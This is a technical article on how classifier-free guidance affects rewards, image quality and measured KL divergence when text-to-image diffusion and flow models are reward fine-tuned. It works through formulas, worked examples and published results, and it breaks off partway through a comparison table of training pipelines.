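# Classifier-free guidance and the measurement of divergence in reward-tuned diffusion models

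## How guidance, reward fine-tuning and the divergence penalty work

Text-to-image generators such as Stable Diffusion start from random noise and remove it in small steps, using a written prompt to steer the result. After the main training, developers often tune the model so that its images score well on a reward model, a program that rates pictures for qualities such as human appeal or fidelity to the prompt. A model tuned only for the score tends to produce images that score well but look bad, so the tuning usually includes a penalty for moving away from the original model. The size of that movement is the divergence, and researchers use it to measure how much the tuning has changed the model.

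Most of these generators also depend on classifier-free guidance (CFG), a sampling technique that exaggerates the effect of the prompt. Guidance changes the images without changing the model's weights. It also changes their reward and the measured divergence, so a divergence figure is hard to interpret without knowing how the calculation accounted for guidance.

### From noise to image

The training recipe of Stable Diffusion 3, which Esser, Kulal and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis*, set out, rests on straight lines between pictures and noise. Take a training image x₀ (in practice a compressed version, which a separate decoder turns back into pixels) and a sample of Gaussian noise ε, and blend them:

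x_t = (1 − t)·x₀ + t·ε

The blend is the clean image at t = 0 and pure noise at t = 1. As t rises, it changes at a constant rate, ε − x₀, called the velocity. The network receives the noisy image, the time t and the prompt, and learns to predict the velocity by minimising the squared error. Many images could produce the same noisy blend, so the best prediction is the average velocity over all of them.

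Generation runs the line backwards. The sampler draws pure noise, computes the velocity, takes a short step against it and repeats:

x_{t−Δt} = x_t − v(x_t, t, prompt)·Δt

The sampler takes many short steps because, at pure noise, the network's best prediction points to the mean of every plausible image, which is a blur. The predicted direction becomes more precise as the image takes shape. One step would be enough if the network could predict the exact line for a single image from the start.

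Models that follow a velocity in this way are called flow models. Older diffusion models use curved paths and usually predict the noise ε instead. Given x_t and t, a simple formula converts one prediction into the other, so what follows applies to both.

### Guidance

Images sampled from the prompted prediction alone match their prompts loosely. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, sharpened the match by contrasting that prediction with one the same network makes when the prompt is empty. To train the network for this, they randomly replaced the condition, which was an object class such as a dog breed rather than a sentence, with a null token. Dropping the condition 10% or 20% of the time worked about equally well, while dropping it 50% of the time was consistently worse. Esser and colleagues used three text encoders and blanked each one independently with a probability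 of 46.4%, so all three were blank in about 10% of training steps (0.464³).

The prediction with the prompt is called the conditional branch and the prediction with an empty prompt the null branch. The conditional minus the null prediction is the conditional contrast, and guidance pushes along it:

v_w = v(null) + w·[v(prompt) − v(null)]

The number w is the guidance scale. At w = 0 the prompt has no effect. At w = 1 the null terms cancel, leaving only the conditional prediction, so there is no guidance. Above 1 the sampler goes past the conditional prediction. At w = 4.5, a common setting for Stable Diffusion 3.5, it uses the conditional prediction plus 3.5 times the difference between the conditional and null predictions. Computing both predictions takes two passes through the network at each step.

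Papers define the guidance scale w in two ways. Ho and Salimans wrote the guided prediction as (1 + w) times the conditional prediction minus w times the null prediction, so their w = 0 means no guidance. Adding one to their w gives the scale in the formula above, which *GuidanceNFT* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) and other papers use. From here on, w = 1 means no guidance, and figures in the older convention are converted.

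Guidance increases the fidelity of generated images but reduces their variety. Ho and Salimans measured both effects on 128-pixel ImageNet images with two standard metrics. Inception score rises when a classifier can label the images confidently. Fréchet inception distance (FID), where lower is better, compares the statistics of a set of generated images with those of real ones, so it worsens when variety is lost. Without guidance, the FID was 7.27 and the Inception score was 82. Light guidance (w = 1.3) improved them to 2.43 and 158. At w = 5, the Inception score rose to 421, but the FID worsened to 21.53, about three times the unguided figure. The strongly guided samples also had visibly saturated colours. Flow models behave in much the same way. Peng and Ma (2026), in *Classifier-Free Guidance in Flow Matching*, describe strong guidance as improving alignment with the condition but risking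 distorted and less diverse output.

### Reward fine-tuning as a sequence of decisions

In reinforcement learning, a system learns from scores on its own attempts. This suits diffusion models because each denoising step amounts to a decision about how to clean up the current sample, as Uehara, Zhao and colleagues (2024) point out in *Understanding Reinforcement Learning-Based Fine-Tuning of Diffusion Models*. At each step, the model takes in the prompt, the time and the noisy image, and its action is to choose the next, slightly cleaner image. The reward comes only at the end, when the reward model scores the finished image.

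An ordinary flow sampler makes no choices, however. The same starting noise always leads to the same picture, so there is no probability for training to raise or lower. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Flow-GRPO*, got round this by injecting fresh noise at every step and adjusting the drift to compensate, so that the distribution of noisy images at each time t stays what it was. Mathematically, they replaced an ordinary differential equation with a stochastic one. Each step becomes a draw from a Gaussian with variance σ_t²·Δt and mean

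m_θ = x_t − [v_θ + (σ_t²/2t)·(x_t + (1 − t)·v_θ)]·Δt

Here v_θ is the velocity from the model being trained, and σ_t = a·√(t/(1 − t)), where the constant a scales the noise.

A training cycle begins with a rollout, the sampling run that produces images. Flow-GRPO draws 24 images for each prompt, using ten denoising steps instead of evaluation's forty to save compute. A reward model scores each image, and the image's advantage is its score minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. If four images scored 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.6, their advantages would be −1.4, 0, 0 and 1.4. Comparing images only with others from the same prompt keeps easy prompts from outweighing hard ones, and it removes the need for a second network to predict expected scores.

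The update then makes every step that led to an above-average image more probable, and every step that led to a below-average one less probable. *DiffusionNFT* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) derives the effect on the velocity for a plain version of this update. Each step of each rollout includes some random noise, and training shifts the predicted step towards the noise that preceded high scores and away from the noise that preceded low ones. Over thousands of iterations, these shifts add up to a different model.

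### The penalty and its formula

Nothing in that cycle protects qualities that the reward does not measure. The usual remedy is to subtract a penalty based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average log-ratio between the probabilities that two models assign to samples from one of them. It is zero when the models agree and grows as they part. The frozen copy of the model from before the tuning, called the reference model, supplies the comparison. In the general form that Uehara and colleagues give, training maximises

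expected reward − β·KL(tuned ‖ reference)

where β, the KL coefficient, sets the exchange rate between the two. The ideal solution has a simple shape: each image keeps its probability under the reference model, multiplied by exp(reward/β) and rescaled so that the total is one. Suppose the reference model finds two images equally likely and one scores 0.1 higher. At β = 0.1 the better image ends up 2.7 times as likely as the other. At β = 0.01 it ends up about 22,000 times as likely, and the weaker image has in effect vanished.

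Nobody can readily compute the probability of a finished image under a diffusion model, so practical methods apply the penalty step by step. Here the Gaussian form pays off. Two Gaussians with the same variance have a KL divergence equal to the squared distance between their means, divided by twice the variance. Subtract the reference model's mean from the tuned model's at the same noisy image, and everything cancels except the difference in velocity. The result is the per-step KL of Liu and colleagues:

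per-step KL = (Δt/2)·[1/σ_t + σ_t·(1 − t)/(2t)]²·‖v_θ − v_ref‖²

So the divergence at each step is a squared velocity difference times a weight that depends on time. The weight deserves a closer look, because it decides which changes count. Putting in the noise schedule above reduces it to

(Δt/2)·(1/a + a/2)²·(1 − t)/t

With equal steps, a velocity change of a given size adds 81 times as much to the KL at t = 0.1, when the picture is almost finished, as at t = 0.9, when it is almost all noise. Changes to composition early in the run therefore add much less to it than changes to fine texture late in the run. The per-step KL also depends on the sampler's noise level, a, as well as on the two models. For the same models and noisy images, it is about 40% higher at a = 0.7 than at a = 1, and it grows without limit as the sampler approaches the deterministic one.

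The per-step figure is also a stand-in for what the penalty is meant to control. Summing these figures over each rollout and averaging over many rollouts gives the divergence between entire denoising paths. That total can never be smaller than the divergence between the finished images, but it can be much larger. *Distribution-Based Regularization for Reward Fine-Tuning Diffusion and Flow Models* (2026) criticizes penalties on velocity differences for this reason, pointing to cases where the path from noise to image changes, and is penalized, although the distribution of final images does not change. Its remedy keeps the velocity penalty to stabilize training and adds a term on the generated images. The step-by-step objective is still used, for instance in *Flow-DPPO* (2026), which credits the penalty with discouraging reward hacking and limiting the loss of pretrained abilities.

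### What happens without the penalty

Reward hacking means that the trained reward rises while qualities it does not measure get worse. *Flow-GRPO* demonstrates this most clearly with an ablation, an experiment that removes one component and keeps the rest. The base model was Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium (SD3.5-Medium), which has 2.5 billion parameters. The reward was GenEval, a benchmark that checks whether an image contains the objects, counts, colours and positions that the prompt specifies.

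| SD3.5-Medium | GenEval | DeQA (image quality) |
|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 0.63 | 4.07 |
| Tuned without KL penalty | 0.95 | 2.77 |
| Tuned with KL penalty | 0.95 | 4.01 |

The models tuned with and without the divergence penalty are indistinguishable on GenEval, the reward used in training. However, the unpenalised model lost 1.30 points on DeQA, a learned score of image quality that was not used in training, while the penalised model lost 0.06. GenEval checks whether an image shows, for example, four red apples on a table, but not whether they look like a photograph, so image quality could fall during training without lowering the GenEval score.

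Liu and colleagues argue that the penalty does more than slow training down, and that stopping an unpenalised run early would not work as well. The table supports them. Both runs reached a reward of 0.95, so a lower reward does not explain why the penalised model kept its quality.

With PickScore, a reward model trained on people's choices between pairs of images, the damage was instead a loss of diversity. Images from different random seeds converged on a single style, and the penalty prevented this. A reward model of this kind rates each image separately, so it can't detect that the images look alike. Average quality scores would miss the problem for the same reason.

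A larger penalty does not always improve images, though. Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Preserving Pretrained CFG Structure in RL for Diffusion Models*, tuned another generator, Z-Image, under four reward settings, each with a default and a larger KL penalty. DeQA was lower with the larger penalty in all four settings, slightly so with GenEval as the reward (3.17 versus 3.24) and substantially so with the preference model HPSv2.1 (3.38 versus 4.05). This result differs from that of the Flow-GRPO ablation, although both concern a pull towards the original model. Part of the explanation may be that the original model's output depends on guidance.

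### One setting that moves three measurements

SD3.5-Medium shows how much depends on it. Zheng, Chen and colleagues evaluated the untuned model with guidance off and on, next to the Flow-GRPO model tuned for GenEval:

| SD3.5-Medium | GenEval | PickScore | Aesthetic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned, no guidance | 0.24 | 20.51 | 5.13 |
| Untuned, with guidance | 0.63 | 22.34 | 5.36 |
| Tuned by Flow-GRPO for GenEval | 0.95 | 22.51 | 5.32 |

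Switching guidance on, with no training at all, added 0.39 to GenEval. More than 5,000 iterations of reward tuning added a further 0.32. For PickScore the imbalance persists even when PickScore is the reward: guidance was worth 1.83 points, and the Flow-GRPO run that trained on it reached 23.50, a gain of 1.16 over the guided starting point. A paper that compares a tuned model with an unguided baseline will report a far larger improvement than one that compares it with a guided baseline. (DiffusionNFT's own headline result, GenEval from 0.24 to 0.98, starts from the unguided figure, because the method trains without guidance.)

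Guidance also affects image quality. Zheng, Wang and colleagues measured untuned Z-Image's DeQA score at 3.02 without guidance, 3.50 at a guidance setting of 2 and 3.92 at 5. That range of 0.90 is not far below the gap of 1.24 between Flow-GRPO's runs with and without the penalty. The scores also suggest why a larger penalty helped Z-Image so little. If the reference model runs without guidance, a larger penalty pulls the tuned model more strongly towards one whose images score about 3.

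*Guidance Matters* (2026) reports that common preference models keep giving higher scores as the guidance scale increases, even after image quality has begun to decline. For the prompt "An astronaut riding a horse", the HPSv2 score of images from Stable Diffusion XL rose from 31.45 at w = 5.5 to 32.60 at w = 20, although by then the guidance was too strong and the picture had started to degrade. ImageReward, another preference model, has the same bias. PickScore and the aesthetic score were exceptions over that range, so whether strong guidance appears to improve images depends partly on the choice of reward model.

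The effect of guidance on these scores depends on the tuning, so it cannot be subtracted as a fixed amount. Guidance raises all of them on untuned SD3.5-Medium. But when Liu, Li and colleagues applied guidance at w = 4 to versions of the same model already tuned with DiffusionNFT, it lowered the trained reward for all three objectives they tried.

Divergence depends on the guidance scale w because the per-step KL formula uses a velocity from each model. That velocity can come from the conditional branch alone or from the guided combination, and the two choices give different figures for the same pair of models. The guidance scale used in the rollout also determines which noisy images the models are compared on. Published settings do not always let a reader reconstruct these choices. For example, Liu, Liu and colleagues list hyperparameters including the group size, the numbers of steps and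 a β of 0.04 or 0.01, but no guidance scale.

The guidance scale w is a confound because it affects the reward, the image quality and the measured divergence together. If one tuned model shows a higher reward and a larger divergence than another, it may have been tuned further, its guidance scale may have been higher, or both. To tell these apart, one needs to know the w used in the rollouts, the evaluation and the divergence calculation.

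## Divergence measured with guidance and without it

Reward tuning changes both the conditional and the null branch. Conditional divergence measures only the change in the conditional branch, while guided divergence compares the tuned and reference models after guidance has combined each model's branches. At w = 4.5, guided divergence can be 64 times conditional divergence even when the two branches' predictions have changed by the same amount. Either divergence can also be zero when the other is not.

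### How the two changes combine

Take one noisy image, one time and one prompt, and write the changes that tuning has made to the two predictions as

d_c = v_tuned(prompt) − v_ref(prompt)

d_0 = v_tuned(null) − v_ref(null)

Collecting terms in the guidance formula gives w·v(prompt) − (w − 1)·v(null). Subtracting the reference model's version from the tuned model's leaves

guided change = w·d_c − (w − 1)·d_0

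Cao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *When Anchors Shift the Target*, state this formula for a training method that penalises guided divergence. The expansion below, and the worked numbers that follow from it, are a derivation and not measurements of trained models. The squared length of the guided change is

w²·‖d_c‖² + (w − 1)²·‖d_0‖² − 2w(w − 1)·⟨d_c, d_0⟩

The first term is the conditional divergence multiplied by w². The second is the change in the null branch, which contributes even though nobody samples images from that branch alone. The third contains the inner product of the two changes, which is positive when they point in similar directions, zero when they are at right angles and negative when they are opposed. The third term has a minus sign because guidance pushes away from the null prediction, so a change that both branches share largely cancels.

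"Divergence" here means the squared length without the weight that multiplies it in the per-step KL. That weight is the same for both measures, so it does not affect their ratio at any one step.

At w = 4.5 the three coefficients are 20.25, 12.25 and 31.5. If d_c has a length of one, the guided figure depends entirely on what the null branch has done:

| Change in the null branch | Conditional divergence | Guided divergence, w = 4.5 |
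|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 20.25 |
| Same as the conditional change | 1 | 1 |
| Equal size, at right angles | 1 | 32.5 |
| Equal size, opposite direction | 1 | 64 |

In the last row, the two parts of the formula add up instead of cancelling, so the guided change has length 4.5 + 3.5 = 8.

Real changes will rarely match any row exactly. For changes of equal size, the guided divergence is 32.5 minus 31.5 times the cosine of the angle between them. At a cosine of 0.9, an angle of about 26 degrees, it is 4.15. The compressed images that these models work on have tens of thousands of dimensions, and with that many dimensions two unrelated directions are almost always close to perpendicular. So if tuning moved the two branches independently by similar amounts, the guided divergence would be close to 32.5.

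Another way to write the guided change is

d_c + (w − 1)·(d_c − d_0)

The second bracket is how much tuning has changed the conditional contrast. Guided divergence therefore gives most weight to changes in how the model responds to the prompt. If tuning makes every picture slightly warmer in colour, with or without a prompt, the changes to the conditional and null branches are nearly equal, and guided divergence stays close to conditional divergence. If tuning instead teaches the model to draw four apples when the prompt asks for four, the null branch may hardly change, because an empty prompt specifies no number. Guided divergence may then be about 20 times conditional divergence. A guided penalty would restrain the change in counting much more than the colour shift, even if the two were equally large in the conditional branch.

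### Changes that each measure misses

Guided divergence is zero whenever w·d_c = (w − 1)·d_0, or d_c = 0.778·d_0 at w = 4.5. Both branches may have changed a lot, but their changes cancel. Cao and colleagues note this case and regard it as useful freedom, because the sampler follows the guided velocity and the branches can adapt together as long as that velocity does not change. They are right for a model that is always run at w = 4.5, since its guided prediction at every noisy image is the same as before.

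However, the cancellation holds at only one guidance scale. If the changes cancel at 4.5, the guided change at another scale u is (1 − u/4.5)·d_0. This is 0.778·d_0 with guidance switched off (u = 1) and −0.778·d_0 at u = 8. Someone who turns the guidance up or down would get a model that differs from the original, even though the divergence measured at 4.5 was zero.

Conditional divergence does not measure changes in the null branch. If only that branch changes, d_c is zero and the conditional divergence is zero, but the guided velocity changes by −(w − 1)·d_0. At w = 4.5, the guided divergence is 12.25 times the squared change in the null branch.

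Image editing is an extreme example. An editing model receives a source picture and a written instruction, and its null branch keeps the picture but drops the instruction. Floros, Koritska and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Classifier-Free Guidance for TI2I Flow Matching*, found that this branch distorted the picture even though it had no instruction to change it. For roughly the first 5% of the path from noise to image, they replaced the null prediction with a velocity pointing straight at the source picture.

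The null prediction appears twice in the guidance formula, once on its own and once inside the contrast. Replacing only the standalone term preserved the source picture better, while replacing both, as a change to the null branch does, severely distorted it. This is probably because replacing the standalone term adds the correction d_0 to the guided velocity, whereas replacing both adds −(w − 1)·d_0, which pushes the result away from the source when w > 1. Neither replacement changed the conditional branch, so the conditional divergence at any given noisy image was zero in both cases. The replacement was deliberate and probably much larger than any change reward tuning makes by accident, so the experiment is weak evidence about the size of the effect in tuned generators.

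One could also cover both blind spots by penalising d_c and d_0 separately. If neither is longer than some limit, the guided change is at most 2w − 1 times that limit, or 8 times at w = 4.5. Cao and colleagues prefer the guided penalty because separate penalties also restrain changes that would have cancelled. The better choice depends on whether users will keep the guidance scale fixed.

The expansion contains only three quantities that depend on the models: ‖d_c‖², ‖d_0‖² and ⟨d_c, d_0⟩. A researcher who records their averages over a set of noisy images can calculate both the conditional divergence and the guided divergence at any w on those images. This takes one more pass through each model, with the empty prompt, than measuring conditional divergence alone.

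### Why the null branch moves

The same network makes both the prompted prediction and the null prediction, which uses an empty prompt. Ho and Salimans chose this over two separate models for its simplicity. A reward update that adjusts the weights to improve the prompted prediction can therefore also change the null prediction, even if the training method never computes a loss on it.

For a small update Δθ to the weights, the changes are approximately

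d_c ≈ J_c·Δθ and d_0 ≈ J_0·Δθ

where J_c and J_0 describe how sensitive each prediction is to each weight. The reward determines Δθ through its effect on the conditional prediction. For the null branch to stay still, the update would have to lie entirely in directions that don't affect it, and nothing in the usual training loss ensures this.

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which many of these methods use, does not solve the problem. It freezes the original weights and trains pairs of small matrices whose products are added to them. Cao and colleagues use adapters of rank 32. The additions apply on every pass through the network, including the pass with the empty prompt. To hold the null branch fixed, the sampler has to switch the adapters off for that pass or take the null prediction from the reference model.

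As DiffusionNFT training continued on SiT-XL/2, an image generator for ImageNet classes, the model's reward under guidance rose, peaked and then fell. Liu, Li and colleagues restored the original null prediction, but most of the decline remained, so damage to that prediction cannot have been the main cause.

Restoring the original null branch sets d_0 to zero and leaves a guided change of w·d_c, which can take the sampler either further from the original model or closer to it. At w = 4.5, this would raise the guided divergence from 1 to 20.25 if the two branches had moved by equal amounts in the same direction, but lower it from 64 to 20.25 if they had moved by equal amounts in opposite directions.

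A guided penalty moves the null branch directly if gradients pass through both predictions during training. To reduce ‖R‖², where R is the guided change, gradient descent moves the conditional prediction along −w·R and the null prediction along +(w − 1)·R. At first, when only the conditional branch has moved, R points in the same direction as d_c, so the penalty pulls the conditional branch back and moves the null branch along d_c. Both movements reduce the penalty, but moving the null branch does not undo what the conditional branch learned from the reward.

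In Cao and colleagues' method, the reward term updates the conditional prediction, and the penalty acts on the guided combination. The GenEval score under guidance rose from 0.63 to 0.96, so the null branch cancelled at most part of the reward's effect on the guided samples, though in principle it could have cancelled all of it. Cao and colleagues compared rewards and image quality, not the sizes of d_c and d_0, so how much the null branch followed the conditional one is unknown.

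### Comparing an unguided model with a guided reference

A third kind of divergence applies guidance to the reference model only. It suits methods that tune a model to work without guidance but want to keep the quality that guidance gave the original. Let g be the reference model's conditional contrast, v_ref(prompt) − v_ref(null). The guided reference predicts v_ref(prompt) + (w − 1)·g, so the difference between the models is

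d_c − (w − 1)·g

and its squared length is

‖d_c‖² − 2(w − 1)·⟨d_c, g⟩ + (w − 1)²·‖g‖²

Before any training, d_c is zero but the last term remains, so at w = 4.5 the divergence starts at 12.25·‖g‖². This comes entirely from applying guidance to only one of the two copies of the model, not from drift.

The figure falls to zero when d_c = 3.5·g. At that point a single pass through the tuned model reproduces the guided output of the original, which is the aim of guidance distillation. By then the conditional divergence has risen from zero to 12.25·‖g‖². So during the same training run, one measure can correctly show the model approaching its reference while the other correctly shows it moving away.

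Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation*, use this comparison to tune SD3.5-Medium, with the reference guided at w = 4.5. They note that without a reward signal, their penalty amounts to guidance distillation. They guide the reference because a strong penalty for diverging from the weaker, unguided original would also work against the reward.

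The distillation appears to be incomplete. Sampling the GenEval-tuned model with additional guidance raised ImageReward from 0.98 without guidance to 1.05 at w = 1.5 and 1.10 at w = 3, while GenEval stayed at 0.92 or 0.93. The paper attributes the improvement partly to the incomplete distillation.

Reward training by itself may do little to close the gap. After tuning for GenEval, Zheng, Wang and colleagues measured an average angle of about 93.5 degrees between d_c and the original conditional contrast g, so the two were almost perpendicular. If d_c were as long as g, a change at that angle would raise the divergence from the guided reference from 12.25 to about 13.7 times ‖g‖². The movement along g needed to close the gap would have to come from the penalty or some other part of the training.

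The choice of reference also affects the results of training, although the evidence is limited. In *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models via Velocity Matching*, Choi, Guo and colleagues (2026) tuned Wan2.1, a 1.3-billion-parameter video model, with no reference penalty, with an unguided reference and with a guided one. All three tuned models generated videos without guidance. On the semantic part of VBench, which measures how well a video matches its prompt, the model scored 76.29 with no penalty, 76.18 with the unguided reference and 78.88 with the guided one. The unguided reference therefore gave no benefit on this measure, while the guided one brought the score closer to the 80.64 that the original model reached with guidance. Without guidance, the original model scored 65.73. The overall VBench score was slightly lower with the guided reference (84.17) than with no penalty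 (84.37).

Cao and colleagues' results are weaker than they first appear, because they evaluated one model with guidance and the other without it. On GenEval, their fully guided method reached an ImageReward of 0.97 when evaluated with guidance at 4.5. A version trained with unguided rollouts and an unguided reference reached 0.54 when evaluated without guidance. Guidance alone raises the untuned model's ImageReward from −0.50 to 0.92.

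Their text-rendering experiment is a fairer test because both versions used w = 4.5 at evaluation. The fully guided method rendered text more accurately (0.97 against 0.94) but had a slightly lower ImageReward (0.79 against 0.83). This comparison still does not isolate the effect of guiding the reference, because the rollouts also differed. Choi and colleagues' experiment provides cleaner evidence for guiding the reference, but it covers only one video model.

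### Whose rollouts supply the noisy images

The changes d_c and d_0 vary from one noisy image to another, so a divergence figure is always an average over some collection of noisy images. The choice of collection is separate from the choice of velocities, so one can compare guided velocities on noisy images from unguided rollouts, or conditional velocities on noisy images from guided rollouts.

The Flow-GRPO objective of Liu, Liu and colleagues averages the per-step KL over the tuned model's own rollouts. If those rollouts are unguided, the formula should use the conditional velocities. If they are guided, it should use the guided velocities, because these determine the Gaussian from which the sampler draws its next step. Summing conditional divergences over guided rollouts gives a number that may still be useful, but it isn't a KL divergence between two samplers and doesn't bound the divergence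 between their finished images, with or without guidance.

Comparing an unguided tuned model with a guided reference can also give a proper KL divergence between denoising paths if the rollouts come from the unguided tuned model and both samplers use the same noise level.

Many recent methods add another complication because they discard the noisy images from the rollout. They mix the finished image with fresh noise and compute the loss on the result, which lets them use fast deterministic samplers. Cao and colleagues do this with images from guided rollouts, and Zhu and colleagues with images from unguided ones. Both draw the images from a slowly updated copy of the model, so the images lag slightly behind the model being trained. *Distribution-Based Regularization for Reward Fine-Tuning Diffusion and Flow Models* notes that the velocity penalty corresponds to a path KL only with the right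 weighting over time, and that the ad hoc weights these methods apply to re-noised images weaken the connection. Cao and colleagues also do not equate their penalty with a KL divergence between finished images.

If an unguided model is exact, the noisy images its sampler visits at each time t have the same distribution as its finished images re-noised to time t. This is because the sampler follows the average velocity of the noising process, so it passes through the same distributions in reverse. With guidance, Liu, Li and colleagues explain, the two distributions can differ even if both branches are exact.

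A one-dimensional calculation gives a sense of the size of the mismatch. Let each "image" be a single number from a normal distribution with mean zero. Across all prompts the variance is 1, and for the chosen prompt it is 0.5. With exact predictions and a deterministic sampler, the guided samples at time t have variance

S_cʷ / S_0ʷ⁻¹

where S_c = 0.5·(1 − t)² + t² and S_0 = (1 − t)² + t². The table gives the variance halfway through the denoising:

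| Source of the noisy images, t = 0.5 | Variance |
|---|---|
| Unguided rollouts, visited or re-noised | 0.375 |
| Guided rollouts at w = 4.5, re-noised | 0.261 |
| Guided rollouts at w = 4.5, visited | 0.137 |

If tuning has changed the conditional velocity by an amount proportional to the number itself, the average squared change is proportional to the variance. The conditional divergence between the same two models would then be 2.7 times as large on unguided rollouts as on the numbers that the guided sampler visits, and 1.9 times as large on re-noised guided samples. Real images need not follow these ratios, and a change concentrated on strongly guided images could reverse the order.

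The mismatch can harm training. Liu, Li and colleagues trained SD3.5-Medium on rollouts at w = 4 with DiffusionNFT, whose update assumes that a reference prediction equals the average velocity of the re-noised samples. Training collapsed sooner when they substituted the velocity calculated from the guidance formula than when they made no correction, but the reward kept rising when they learned the average velocity from the guided samples. Their experiment tested the reward update, not the divergence penalty, but both depend on which noisy images the training uses.

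Stochastic samplers can produce yet another distribution. Flow-GRPO's adjustment for its added noise is exact only when the velocity is the average velocity of a noising process. A guided velocity generally isn't, so guided rollouts may pass through different noisy images with added noise than without it.

### Changing the guidance scale at a fixed β

At a fixed β, the effective penalty on a given change can depend heavily on w. The table extends the worked cases to other guidance scales, again with d_c of unit length. Its last column gives the divergence, in units of ‖g‖², before training when only the reference is guided.

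| w | Null branch unmoved | Both moved alike | Right angles | Opposite | Only the reference guided, before training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 4 | 1 | 5 | 9 | 1 |
| 4.5 | 20.25 | 1 | 32.5 | 64 | 12.25 |
| 6 | 36 | 1 | 61 | 121 | 25 |

One of the values of β in Flow-GRPO is 0.04. If the null branch does not change, a guided penalty with this β at w = 4.5 penalizes a given conditional change as much as a conditional penalty with β = 0.81. Dividing β by w², which gives about 0.002, would restore the original strength. But if both branches change in the same way, no adjustment is necessary, and dividing by w² would make the penalty about 20 times too weak. A β from a guided method therefore has no fixed equivalent in an unguided one.

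The effect on training also depends on where the reward acts. Consider a small update for which the reward rises in proportion to the change in velocity, and hold the null branch still. Choose units so that a reward and a penalty on the same velocity balance at a change of 1. At w = 4.5 the three arrangements then settle at these values:

| Reward acts on | Penalty acts on | Conditional change | Guided change |
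|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional velocity | Conditional velocity | 1 | 4.5 |
| Guided velocity | Guided velocity | 0.22 | 1 |
| Conditional velocity | Guided velocity | 0.05 | 0.22 |

For the same β, the guided change in the first row is about 20 times that in the last. The first row describes a model trained without guidance and then sampled with it. The middle row describes a pipeline that uses guidance consistently, where β has its usual meaning for the guided velocity. The last row resembles Cao and colleagues' method, except that their null branch is not held fixed, which weakens the penalty by an unknown amount.

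When only the reference is guided, raising w leaves the coefficient of ‖d_c‖² at 1, so it does not scale up the penalty on changes in the conditional prediction. Instead, it moves the point where the penalty is zero, from d_c = g at w = 2 to d_c = 3.5·g at w = 4.5. A larger β therefore holds the model closer to the guided original and pulls it away from its own starting point.

The choice of noisy images changes the averages of d_c, d_0 and g without adding any such factor of w to the formula, so its effect on the penalty has to be measured.

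Cao and colleagues' sweep over guidance scales shows how hard these effects are to separate. They trained a text-rendering model at w = 1, 2, 4.5 and 6, using the same scale for the rollouts, the reference and the evaluation. Their set-up specifies a single penalty weight of 10⁻⁴. If the null branch did not change, the penalty on a given change in the conditional branch would be 36 times as heavy at w = 6 as at w = 1. Yet the models at 4.5 and 6 learned faster early on. The null branch may have changed along with the conditional one, the penalty may have been too light to matter at any of these scales, or better images from guided rollouts may have offset the heavier penalty. At w = 6 the images became oversaturated and performance dropped sharply after 150 steps, so the nominally heavier penalty did not prevent the damage. Recording d_c and d_0 during the sweep would show whether the penalty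 had become heavier.

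## What pipelines that train with guidance measure

Early reward-tuning pipelines left guidance on during training because untuned generators depend on it. Papers rarely report all four guidance settings (for the rollouts, the gradients, the divergence penalty and the evaluation), so readers often have to infer the missing ones from code or published scores.

### The early pipelines

Black, Janner and colleagues (2023) introduced DDPO, an early method for reward-tuning diffusion models, in *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning*. They sampled Stable Diffusion with a guidance scale of w = 5. When they trained only the conditional prediction, performance fell rapidly after the first round of tuning. They suspected that each update left the guidance scale badly matched to the model, so the next round learned from worse images. They therefore also trained with the guided prediction,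 at the same fixed w. In a test with a simpler training method, this made no difference over a single round but was essential over several.

DDPO has no penalty for moving away from the original model. *DPOK* (Fan, Watkins and colleagues, 2023) adds one based on the per-step KL between the tuned and pretrained models. The formula alone doesn't show whether an implementation computes this KL from guided or conditional predictions.

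The same is true of *Adjoint Matching* (Domingo-Enrich, Drozdzal and colleagues, 2024), which compares one velocity from each model and penalises the difference. It also requires a specific sampler noise level, which is a = √2 in Flow-GRPO's notation. At that level, the factor (1/a + a/2)² in the per-step KL reaches its minimum of 2. At Flow-GRPO's setting of a = 0.7, the factor is 3.16. So the same velocity difference would give a 58% higher per-step KL in Flow-GRPO, even if both methods handled guidance identically.

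### What Flow-GRPO's penalty compares

In the Flow-GRPO paper, Liu and colleagues write their KL in terms of v_θ and v_ref, with no guidance scale. Their scores for untuned SD3.5-Medium show that they evaluated with guidance. They report 0.63 on GenEval, 0.59 on text rendering, and a PickScore of 22.34 on DrawBench, a varied set of test prompts. In the DiffusionNFT paper, Zheng and colleagues obtained the same three scores with guidance and far lower ones without it. They also describe Flow-GRPO as relying on guidance, and the Flow-GRPO changelog lists training without guidance on SD3 only from October 2025, five months after the method appeared. The original rollouts therefore very probably used guidance.

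Judging by the update rule, the original KL penalty almost certainly compared guided predictions from both models. The rule multiplies each advantage by the probability of a recorded denoising step under the model in training, divided by its probability under the model that generated it. In their instructions for adapting the code, Liu and colleagues explain that this ratio should be exactly 1 when the two models are identical, and that any other value suggests a mismatch between the sampling and training code. Guided rollouts with an unguided training pass would fail this check, because the predicted means would differ even with identical weights. So the training pass has to apply guidance too, and the KL formula uses the mean from that pass.

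VeRL-Omni, an open-source library for reward-tuning image generators, has a later implementation of Flow-GRPO that works this way. *How to Integrate a New Diffusion Model for FlowGRPO Training*, from its documentation, describes the training pass. The pass calls the network with the prompt. If guidance is on, it calls the network again with a negative prompt in place of the empty prompt and combines the two predictions. It then returns the step's log-probability, mean and standard deviation. The per-step KL is computed from the mean and standard deviation, which both describe the guided sampler.

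DanceGRPO (Xue, Wu and colleagues, 2025) trains image and video models in a similar way but omits the reference penalty by default. The table lists these pipelines alongside Cao and colleagues' guided method and the runs in *Flow-DPPO*. Entries marked "Inferred" follow from the ratio argument.

| Pipeline | Rollout scale | Prediction that receives gradients | Divergence penalty or measure | Evaluation |
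|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDPO | 5 | Guided, through both branches | None | 5 |
| Flow-GRPO, original version | Guided, scale not in the paper | Guided (inferred) | Guided against guided (inferred) | Guided |
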